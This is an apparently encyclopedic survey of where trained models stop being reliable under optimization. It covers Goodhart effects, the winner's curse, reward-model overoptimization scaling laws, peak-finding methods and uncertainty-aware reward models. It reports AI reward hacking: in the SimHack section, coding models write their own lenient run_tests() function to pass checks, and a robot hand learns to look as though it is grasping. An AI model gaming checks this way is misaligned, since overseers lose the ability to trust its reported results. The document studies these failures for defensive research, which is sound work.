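# Finding where a trained model stops being reliable before optimization pushes it there

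## What a reliability boundary is and why optimization finds it

A trained machine learning model's reliability boundary is the edge of the set of inputs or outputs on which it is accurate enough, or behaves as intended, for a stated purpose. The boundary matters most when another process uses the model for guidance. For example, a search that keeps whatever a scoring model rates highest will eventually find cases that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the boundary before the search reaches it, though some think this is impossible.

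A model's reliability boundary depends on what the model is used for. A model that predicts melting points to within 50 degrees may be good enough for screening candidate alloys but useless for designing a furnace, so one model can have many boundaries. Materials scientists call the region inside the boundary a model's domain of applicability. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimates this region from how densely the training data surround a new material. Which materials belong inside depends on a criterion that someone has to choose, such as a maximum tolerable error, and a stricter criterion gives a smaller region.

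### Competence and intended behaviour

Past its reliability boundary, a model may become bad at the task, or it may stay skilled but put the skill to the wrong use. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses "capability misgeneralization" for incompetence on unfamiliar inputs and "goal misgeneralization" for competent pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which an agent learned to play a video game where a coin always sat at the end of the level. On new levels with the coin elsewhere, the agent could still solve the level but no longer went for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a stricter definition than the everyday one, requiring that the model be capable of the intended goal in the new setting and that its behaviour fit some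 other goal instead.

A model's boundary of competence may therefore lie in a different place from its boundary of intended behaviour. Testing the agent's skill on new levels would not have shown the experimenters whether it was pursuing the coin. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, measures that normally improve generalization may be useless or harmful when the model has learned the wrong goal. An incompetent agent tends to achieve little, but one that keeps its skills can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

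### Optimizing against a reward model

Language model developers seldom have a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The human judge preferred the second answer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the usual statistical model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the judge has a 73% chance of preferring A, and if A scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these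 probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the two scores.

This score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. Nobody can measure the true reward directly, so experiments often use a stronger "gold" reward model in its place. The policy is the model that writes the answers, and the reference policy is that model before optimization.

Developers optimize against a reward model in two main ways. Best-of-n samples n answers from the reference policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy, because an unconstrained policy will exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

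The customary measure of drift is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence,

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the optimized policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Either n or the KL divergence can measure optimization pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for a high score, but only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable effect.

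As drift grows, the reward model has to score answers unlike the ones it learned from. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or calibrated on and the inputs it now receives. New users or new topics often cause such shifts, but here the optimizer causes the shift, always in the direction of high scores.

Overoptimization occurs when further gains in proxy reward lower the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the optimization strength beyond which the true reward falls. The paper also proves that under best-of-n and some related methods, the expected true reward has at most one turning point as optimization strength increases. It can rise all the way, rise and then fall, fall all the way, or fall and later recover. An imperfect reward model does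 not by itself determine which of these happens.

### The winner's curse

Selection picks out errors for the same reason that auction winners tend to overpay. Each bidder estimates what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is likely to be one of the overestimates, so the winner tends to pay too much. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a general version of this result. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value, and takes that estimate at face value, should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and their estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate then has an expected value of 0.85, all of which is error.

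The effect can be large in language model systems that improve themselves. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small, fixed set of test items. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

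Larger samples reduce noise but not systematic error, which makes the winner's curse worse here than in its textbook version. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates a refugee resettlement programme in which, by construction, no way of assigning people to cities could beat random assignment. A published method, which trains a model to predict employment, optimizes the assignments against a model and uses predicted outcomes to estimate the gain, still reported gains of around 60%. The paper shows that the standard reassurances (an accurate and well-calibrated model, randomly assigned historical data, a rich enough model family, separate data for choosing and for evaluating) do not rule this out even in combination. A model can have a small bias on the historical data and a large one on the cases that a new policy favours,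 so accuracy on a historical test set does not show how accurate the model will be on the cases the optimizer selects.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways this happens into four types in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

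- Regressional: selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal. This is the winner's curse.
- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the relationship that held among ordinary cases breaks down. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design tolerance is one of their examples.
- Causal: an intervention changes the measure without the goal, or alters the link between them. A teacher who changes test scores teaches nobody anything.
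- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own works on the measure. In the (possibly legendary) story of colonial India, the British offered a bounty on dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, which is an extremal effect. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their experiments because their GPT-3-family policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for policies that can.

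Some kinds do more harm than others. Gao and colleagues show that when quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent and normal, expected true reward always rises with proxy reward, but more slowly. This regressional effect wastes effort but never makes the outcome worse. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) proves that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Extremal effects can also turn gains into losses. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), they are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply once the search leaves the range of typical outputs.

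### A flaw in one answer out of a thousand

A small calculation shows both patterns. Suppose the true quality of an answer is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, also with variance 1. True quality then accounts for half of the proxy's variance of 2, so an answer with proxy score x has an expected true quality of x/2.

For best-of-n, the calculation also needs the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.25 for n = 50. For n = 1,000, an approximation from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 3.24. Multiplying by √2, the proxy's standard deviation, gives the winner's expected proxy score, and halving that gives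 its expected quality. With ten candidates, the expected proxy score is 2.18 and the expected quality is 1.09. These rise to 3.18 and 1.59 with fifty candidates, and to 4.58 and 2.29 with a thousand. Expected quality keeps increasing as n grows.

Now let one answer in 1,000 have a true quality of −5 and a proxy score of 10. Ordinary answers practically never score 10, which is seven standard deviations above their mean, so a flawed answer wins whenever the sample contains one. The chance that n candidates contain none is $0.999^n$. If $q_n$ is the expected quality without the flaw, the expected quality with it is

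$$0.999^n \cdot q_n + (1 - 0.999^n) \cdot (-5).$$

For ten candidates, this is 0.990 × 1.09 − 0.010 × 5, or about 1.0. For fifty, it is 0.951 × 1.59 − 0.049 × 5, or about 1.3. For a thousand, it is 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 × 5, or about −2.3.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a flawed winner | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
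| 50 | 2.9 | 5% | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

Quality peaks at roughly 43 candidates, the hacking threshold of this toy system, and by about 350 the search does no better than a single random draw. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline.

Ordinary testing gives little warning either. A random test of 100 answers misses the flaw with probability $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. A tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one flawed case, and would still have to recognize it as bad. Average accuracy doesn't help, because the flaw lowers the share of random answer pairs that the proxy orders correctly only from 75% to 74.85%.

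In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) makes the same point about language models used as judges: a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a calibration measure and still dominate what the optimizer produces. Wahi also tested a toy system with five possible outputs, placing the scoring error on the output that the reference policy already produced half of the time. Best-of-n then lowered the true reward from the start. A boundary can therefore lie close to the reference policy, and a limit on KL divergence protects only to the extent that the errors lie far from that policy.

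### What it would take to be safe from the flaw

A developer using this reward model might want to locate the boundary before the search begins. That means knowing which answers the model misjudges, or at least that quality will peak near 43 candidates.

She might settle for detecting the boundary from the model's own signals as each answer comes up. Possible signals include the model's stated confidence, the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models, and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. A signal can have good calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, but poor discrimination, the ability to rank right cases above wrong ones, or vice versa. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a random right case outranks a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Disagreement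 within an ensemble also misses shared error, a mistake that all the members make together. For example, the ensemble looks certain if every member gives the flawed answer a 10.

Finally, the optimizer has to stay within the boundary, and a warning has no effect unless the selection rule uses it. Sometimes the optimizer can stay within the boundary without anyone finding the flaw first. For example, a cap of ten candidates achieves 1.0 of the 1.3 available units of quality. But the cap works only because the flaw is so rare. If one answer in 20 had it, choosing from ten candidates would give an expected quality of about −1.4.

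Researchers disagree about which of these demands they can meet. Some think developers can measure the boundary by optimizing at increasing strength against a trusted stand-in for true reward and noting where quality starts to fall. Others favor pessimism, which scores an option by a low estimate of its value so that uncertainty counts against it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a selection rule of this kind kept improving with more candidates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while ordinary best-of-n improved and then declined. Advocates of abstention want the model to answer only where they can bound its errors. They judge it by its coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate on those cases. Adversarial testers prefer to search for failures, using people or other models, before optimization reaches them.

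The remaining view is that nobody can locate the boundary ahead of time. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that, for general-purpose AI, no formal expression captures the true goal, so nobody can know the tails of the gap between proxy and goal, and therefore nobody can know the point at which optimization becomes harmful. On this view, developers should limit the optimizer, for example with a quantilizer, which picks at random among the better-scoring options instead of taking the best.

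## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimized before quality falls

The most direct way to find a reward model's limit is to optimize past it deliberately, in a test where nothing depends on the outcome. A developer optimizes against the model at increasing strength, has a trusted judge score the results, and notes where the scores start to fall.

This also saves labels. In the toy system above, one answer in 1,000 had a hidden flaw, and a tester who checked random answers needed about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. Suppose she instead draws 1,000 answers and checks only the one the reward model scores highest. That answer has the flaw 63% of the time, so repeating this three times gives her the same 95% chance with only three answers to check, although she still has to generate 3,000.

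### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues turned the idea into a systematic measurement. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced the human judge with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They kept 10,000 pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward, scaled so that the unoptimized policy averaged 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

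Gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, a simple formula fitted each optimization method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly the proxy's errors reduce quality. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal effects, in which the proxy breaks down on unfamiliar answers. Each method has its own α and β.

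The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β log d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of βd.

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. The curve is very flat near the peak, and the reward is 1.2 with either 150 or 22,000 candidates. A developer who misjudges the best n by a factor of ten in either direction loses at most about 4% of the gain, so a rough chart can be good enough if the curve really has this shape.

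Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. The formula then predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. This is some evidence that a developer can measure the curve at moderate optimization strength and calculate the rest, which is the best argument for charting it.

The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the researchers could predict the peak reward for different sizes. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The effect of data was less regular, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy had less to gain from optimization than the 1.2-billion one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

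However, a KL budget in nats does not carry over from one optimizer to another. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the previous step's policy, and KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. This explains the far larger KL divergences of reinforcement learning mentioned earlier. KL divergence also includes changes unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The proxy reward was a better common scale for the two methods.

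In these experiments, strengthening the usual penalty on KL divergence made the policy settle closer to the reference policy but did not change the gold reward at any given distance, so the peak stayed at the same distance. The penalty worked like stopping the run early. It can keep a policy from passing the peak, but only if someone has already worked out how strong it should be. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

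### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO) or related methods, which train the policy directly on preference pairs to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. This leaves no separate proxy to exploit, so one might expect that quality would no longer peak and then fall as optimization continues.

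In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants called IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and used GPT-4 to judge how often each model's summary beat a human-written one. Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With a weak penalty, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. How far a model could be optimized before quality fell also depended on the method, and the largest model showed little or no overoptimization under IPO.

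An example from the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one judgment that A beats B and another that B beats A. A policy that gives A and B half the probability each minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that puts almost all the probability on C, which nobody has compared with either. The data fix only the relative probabilities of A and B, so training can drift towards C without increasing the loss.

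The training statistics weren't useful for detecting a drop in quality, so somebody had to judge the outputs. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at telling preferred from rejected answers had little or no correlation with its win rate.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate more firmly than they support either equation. The choice of formula matters little for interpolation, but the two diverge at large d, so extrapolating from a few early measurements is riskier here than in the best-of-n experiment.

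### Locating the peak from labelled answers

A proxy can also be wrong without making true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a proxy overrating every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n never causes a decline. Whether true reward falls depends on how it varies along the proxy's ranking.

Khalaf and colleagues build their method on this. Rank the reference policy's answers by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The winner among n candidates has the probability density $n u^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1 as n grows. If r(u) is the average true reward at rank u, best-of-n earns

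$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

Their theorem that f has at most one turning point concerns selection methods, such as best-of-n, that steadily shift probability towards higher ranks as optimization strength increases. As published, it covers any bounded, non-negative true reward.

That claim is too broad. Suppose true reward is 1 for ranks between 0.4 and 0.6 and for ranks above 0.99, and 0 everywhere else. Best-of-n then earns an average of 0.210 with one candidate, 0.220 with two, 0.093 with eight and 0.634 with a hundred, so its reward rises, falls and rises again. The proof fails because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as rank increases. This is plausible for a proxy that is sound on ordinary answers and goes wrong only on the answers it ranks highest,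 but a developer has to check it.

With that condition in place, the two ends of the ranking largely determine which of the four possible shapes the curve takes.

| Regime | True reward among the lowest-ranked answers | True reward among the highest-ranked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with rank | Rises with rank |
| Reward hacking | Rises with rank | Falls with rank |
| Reward grokking (decline, then recovery) | Falls with rank | Rises with rank |
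| Immediate decline | Falls with rank | Falls with rank |

If true reward begins to decline at a very low point in the ranking, the calculated peak lies below n = 1, the smallest possible number of candidates. Quality then drops from the start, even though the two ends match the "hacking" row.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point in four steps.

1. Collect a sample of answers from the reference policy, each with a proxy reward and a true reward.
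2. Replace every proxy reward with its rank in the sample.
3. Use the labelled answers to estimate the slope of f, which is proportional to $\int_0^1 r(u)(1 + n \ln u)\, u^{n-1} du$.
4. Find the n at which the slope is zero, with a standard method such as bisection, and round it to a whole number.

The example r(u) = u − u¹⁰⁰ can be solved by hand. True reward rises until about the 95th percentile of the proxy's ranking, then falls to zero at the top. The expected true reward with n candidates is f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which is 0.49 for one candidate, 0.82 for ten and 0.49 again for a hundred. It peaks at exactly n = 10.

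Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true reward, and the proxies were much smaller models trained on its judgments, some with 25% label noise. Where hacking appeared, they found the peak in true reward by tuning n, the number of candidates. They also tuned a softer rule, which picks an answer at random but gives higher-scoring answers a better chance. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, this rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at around 50 candidates.

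The same paper offers a way to preview reinforcement learning without training. Best-of-Poisson draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional ones, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. When proxy rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the proxy reward it achieves. The policy at that minimum is the theoretical optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A developer could therefore preview many penalty strengths by sampling, though Gao and colleagues' results show that actual training can use much more KL divergence to reach the same proxy reward.

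Tuning n carefully may be enough to make best-of-n work well. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that with the right n, plain best-of-n is statistically and computationally optimal when the goal is to win comparisons against other policies. It is still vulnerable to reward hacking when n is too large. The paper also proposes a regularized version whose performance guarantee does not deteriorate as n grows, but it has a different parameter to tune.

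HedgeTune depends entirely on its true-reward labels. Khalaf and colleagues suggest obtaining them through a one-time calibration with an expensive reward model or a language model as judge, but the sample has to be large enough to contain the errors. In the toy system with one flawed answer in 1,000, a random sample of 300 would contain no flawed answer about three times out of four. HedgeTune would then find no peak and recommend as many candidates as possible. Labelling some winners at high n, as in the opening example, would guard against this.

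### How much optimization the data can support

A developer who collects more preference data wants to know how much further she can optimize. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of data but found no clean law for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a law in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats.

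Their model is very simple. Every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. The comparisons are collected without knowing which prompt will come up. Under these assumptions no policy, however cleverly it uses the data, can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

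One of the proof's two parts concerns the budget. The reference policy samples answers without regard to reward, so its chance of producing a very good one is as small as the tail of the normal distribution. An optimized policy has to shift probability towards those answers, and a standard inequality for relative entropy limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

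The other part concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. An answer that nobody compared has only average expected reward, so choosing it gains nothing. At best, the policy picks the best compared answer, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can achieve at least about 1/√2 of the upper bound when the budgets are large. The policy compares every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses up the M comparisons and gives a complete ranking. It then chooses the highest-ranked relevant answer.

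The budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Suppose M is 100,000 and p is 1%. The data then support a budget of at most log(2,001), or 7.6 nats. Doubling M raises this limit to 8.3 nats, an increase of 0.69, and raises the maximum gain by 4.5%. To double the budget to 15.2 nats, the developer would need about 200 million comparisons. In best-of-n, an extra 0.69 nats corresponds to doubling n, so doubling the data supports at most twice as many candidates. With the pairwise construction, which only achieves the lower bound, it supports about 1.4 times as many.

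A 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied the preferences, and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on M of them, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The researchers ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 candidates, and recorded the highest gold reward for each proxy. A straight line in √(log M) explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in that reward. It explained about 95% to 96% when the labels were noisy, with about a third disagreeing with the gold model's ranking. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse. For the smallest proxies, a plain log M fitted about as well, which is unsurprising because √(log M) only ranges from 2.5 to 3.6.

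The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact form of that growth is less certain. The theorem limits the gain from optimization but doesn't explain why quality falls. In the model, an ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the data, and optimizing it too hard brings no further benefit but does no harm. Quality declines in real systems because their proxies are worse than ideal. Nobody can look up p for a real dataset, so the law is most useful for adjusting a budget that has already been measured, for example after a new round of labelling.

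### Forecasting a training run

Measuring the curve requires generating and scoring many answers for best-of-n, and doing training runs for reinforcement learning, where the result can vary from run to run. Learning from small runs and simulating the big one takes less compute.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measures when models that are learning to program start exploiting loopholes in how their solutions are checked. In one of its environments, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution but does not provide the function, so the model can write its own and make it too lenient. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit such a loophole.

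For each programming problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack, or anything else, rather than simulating the model's weights. It draws simulated attempts, then updates the probabilities for all problems using rules fitted to earlier runs. Repeating the simulation many times gives a range of possible onset steps.

Deng and colleagues fitted the rules to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted when hacking would begin for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted ranking of recipes by risk had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict its other runs was less accurate, with an error of 23.5%. The researchers also picked orders of training problems with the simulator's help, and these delayed hacking by 97% on average compared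 with four standard orders.

How often a model hacked before training did not reliably predict how soon it would reach onset. One policy with a higher initial rate took much longer to reach onset than a policy that hardly hacked at first. This is a reason to measure the whole training process rather than judge the boundary from the untrained policy alone.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that recognizes the hack. It can forecast when a known exploit will take over, but the simulation omits any exploit the detector misses. The 50% mark is a convention, and true reward may peak well before it.

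### Where the measurements fall short

Gao and colleagues list the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one about potholes, which had a gold reward of 0.55.

The gold model was the experiment's standard of truth, but it wrongly preferred the pothole to the sponge. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work: they measure the gap between a proxy and its labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. They illustrate the second gap with a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. They add that reward models may be correlated with each other. If the proxy and gold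 model share an error, the measured curve keeps rising while real quality falls, and the developer overestimates how far the proxy can safely be optimized. Those who think the breaking point cannot be located see the gap between labels and what people want as the fundamental obstacle.

None of the curves above used fresh human judgments as the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, and Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work. Arguably, the judge only needs to be more reliable than the proxy on the answers the optimizer finds. People can also check a few of the answers selected at high n, which would expose crude flaws but not flaws that also fool people.

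The coefficients apply to only one combination of proxy, policy, prompts and optimizer. For best-of-n, refitting after a change of proxy takes fairly little work, because the stored answers and their gold rewards stay valid and the new proxy only has to score those answers. A new policy requires new answers and new labels, and a new reinforcement learning recipe requires new runs or a simulator that covers that recipe.

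Averaging hides differences between questions. On the riddle, gold reward fell, recovered and reached a new high as n grew, while the average over many questions rose smoothly and then fell. A budget that is right on average will be too large for some questions and too small for others.

For problems with checkable answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, calculate a separate budget for each question. Suppose the proxy rewards of right and wrong answers to a question both follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. The best of n draws lies roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above its mean. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the wider spread, the right ones win at first and the wrong ones eventually overtake them, at about

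$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.3, the crossover comes at about 260 candidates. If the spreads differ by 0.4 instead, it comes at about 23. Similar questions can therefore need very different budgets, and small errors in estimating the spreads can greatly change the estimated crossover.

Yano and colleagues estimate these quantities without labels. Once their program has sampled at least 32 candidates, it fits two overlapping normal distributions to the proxy rewards and assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the right answers. It stops sampling when n reaches the estimated crossover. They tested this rule on mathematics and programming problems, using a reward model that was especially prone to hacking. On the problems where hacking occurred, the rule was more accurate than ordinary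 best-of-n and used far fewer samples. The rule brought no improvement on problems where accuracy kept rising with n.

The assumption about the two groups fails on exactly the questions where the proxy is most wrong, where it scores bad answers higher on average than good ones. Even with a correct budget for each question, the developer doesn't know which candidates are bad. To find out, the developer needs a warning sign for each answer, such as disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

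## Letting the evaluator's uncertainty restrain the optimizer

A reward model normally returns a single number for each answer, whether its training data contained thousands of similar answers or none. If it also returned a good estimate of its possible error, the optimizer could discount high scores that rest on little evidence. The developer would then not need to know in advance how many candidates are too many. In the toy system with one flawed answer in 1,000, an optimizer that discounted the flawed answer's score of 10 because it was uncertain could search a million candidates without choosing that answer.

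### Noisy labels and missing data

Suppose a hundred people compare two jokes and split evenly. A reward model trained on their judgments has plenty of data about these jokes, and it correctly predicts that the next judge is equally likely to prefer either one. Then suppose the model scores an answer in a language that never appeared in its training data. The score is close to a guess, although judges who read the language might all agree about the answer. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric, meaning randomness that more data cannot remove, and the second epistemic, meaning a lack of knowledge that more data could fix.

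Only epistemic uncertainty shows where the evaluator stops being reliable. An optimizer that avoids aleatoric uncertainty will avoid answers that people disagree about, which may or may not be desirable, but it can still move into regions where the evaluator had no training data.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Each of its reward models outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution of scores, where the standard deviation captures how much people disagree. Comparing several such models captures uncertainty from missing data. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) also estimates a whole distribution of rewards, but it models only the aleatoric part, which comes from disagreement. A developer who used the width of that distribution to detect where the model becomes unreliable might get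 a warning about the jokes, where people disagree, but not about the foreign language, where data is missing.

### How to estimate what the reward model has not learned

Deep ensembles are the most common way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. A developer trains several reward models on the same data with different random seeds, then uses the average of their scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. The models agree on answers like those in the training data because they were all fitted to that data. On other answers, the differences left over from their random starting points show up as a spread in scores. Ensembles take more compute than a single model because every model has to score every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead trained three small scoring heads on one shared network and reached gold rewards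 similar to those of three full models.

Methods based on the last layer need only one reward model. The final step of a reward model multiplies a vector e, its internal summary of the prompt and answer, by a vector of weights. Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, assume that the summary is good and that the error comes from the weights, which depend on the limited preference data. Their uncertainty is

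$$u = b\sqrt{e^\top M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

where the sum runs over all answers in the training data, λ is a small constant that keeps M invertible, and b sets the width of the confidence interval. Apart from the scaling factor, this is the standard deviation that Bayesian linear regression would give. The matrix M records how much data lie in each direction. Suppose e has two dimensions, λ is 1, and the training data contain 100 answers at (1, 0) and a single one at (0, 1). Then M has 101 and 2 on its diagonal. With b = 1, a new answer at (1, 0) has an uncertainty of √(1/101), or 0.10, and a new answer at (0, 1) has 0.71. An answer at (0, 3), further out in the thin direction, has 2.1. The developer can compute M once and store its inverse, so the extra cost per answer is small.

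A distributional reward model outputs a range of rewards directly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train one to predict quantiles and use held-out data to set how wide the interval must be to contain the true reward with a chosen probability. They then give answers with wide intervals less weight in reinforcement learning. In their motivating example, the policy wrote four answers to a request for a "brief and practical tip". The reward model gave a good, short answer 8.0 points and a long one full of buzzwords 20.0. A popular training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, here 9.0. The unreliable 20.0 had raised that average above the good answer's reliable 8.0, so the good answer received a negative training signal (−0.15) and the bad one a strongly positive signal (+1.66).

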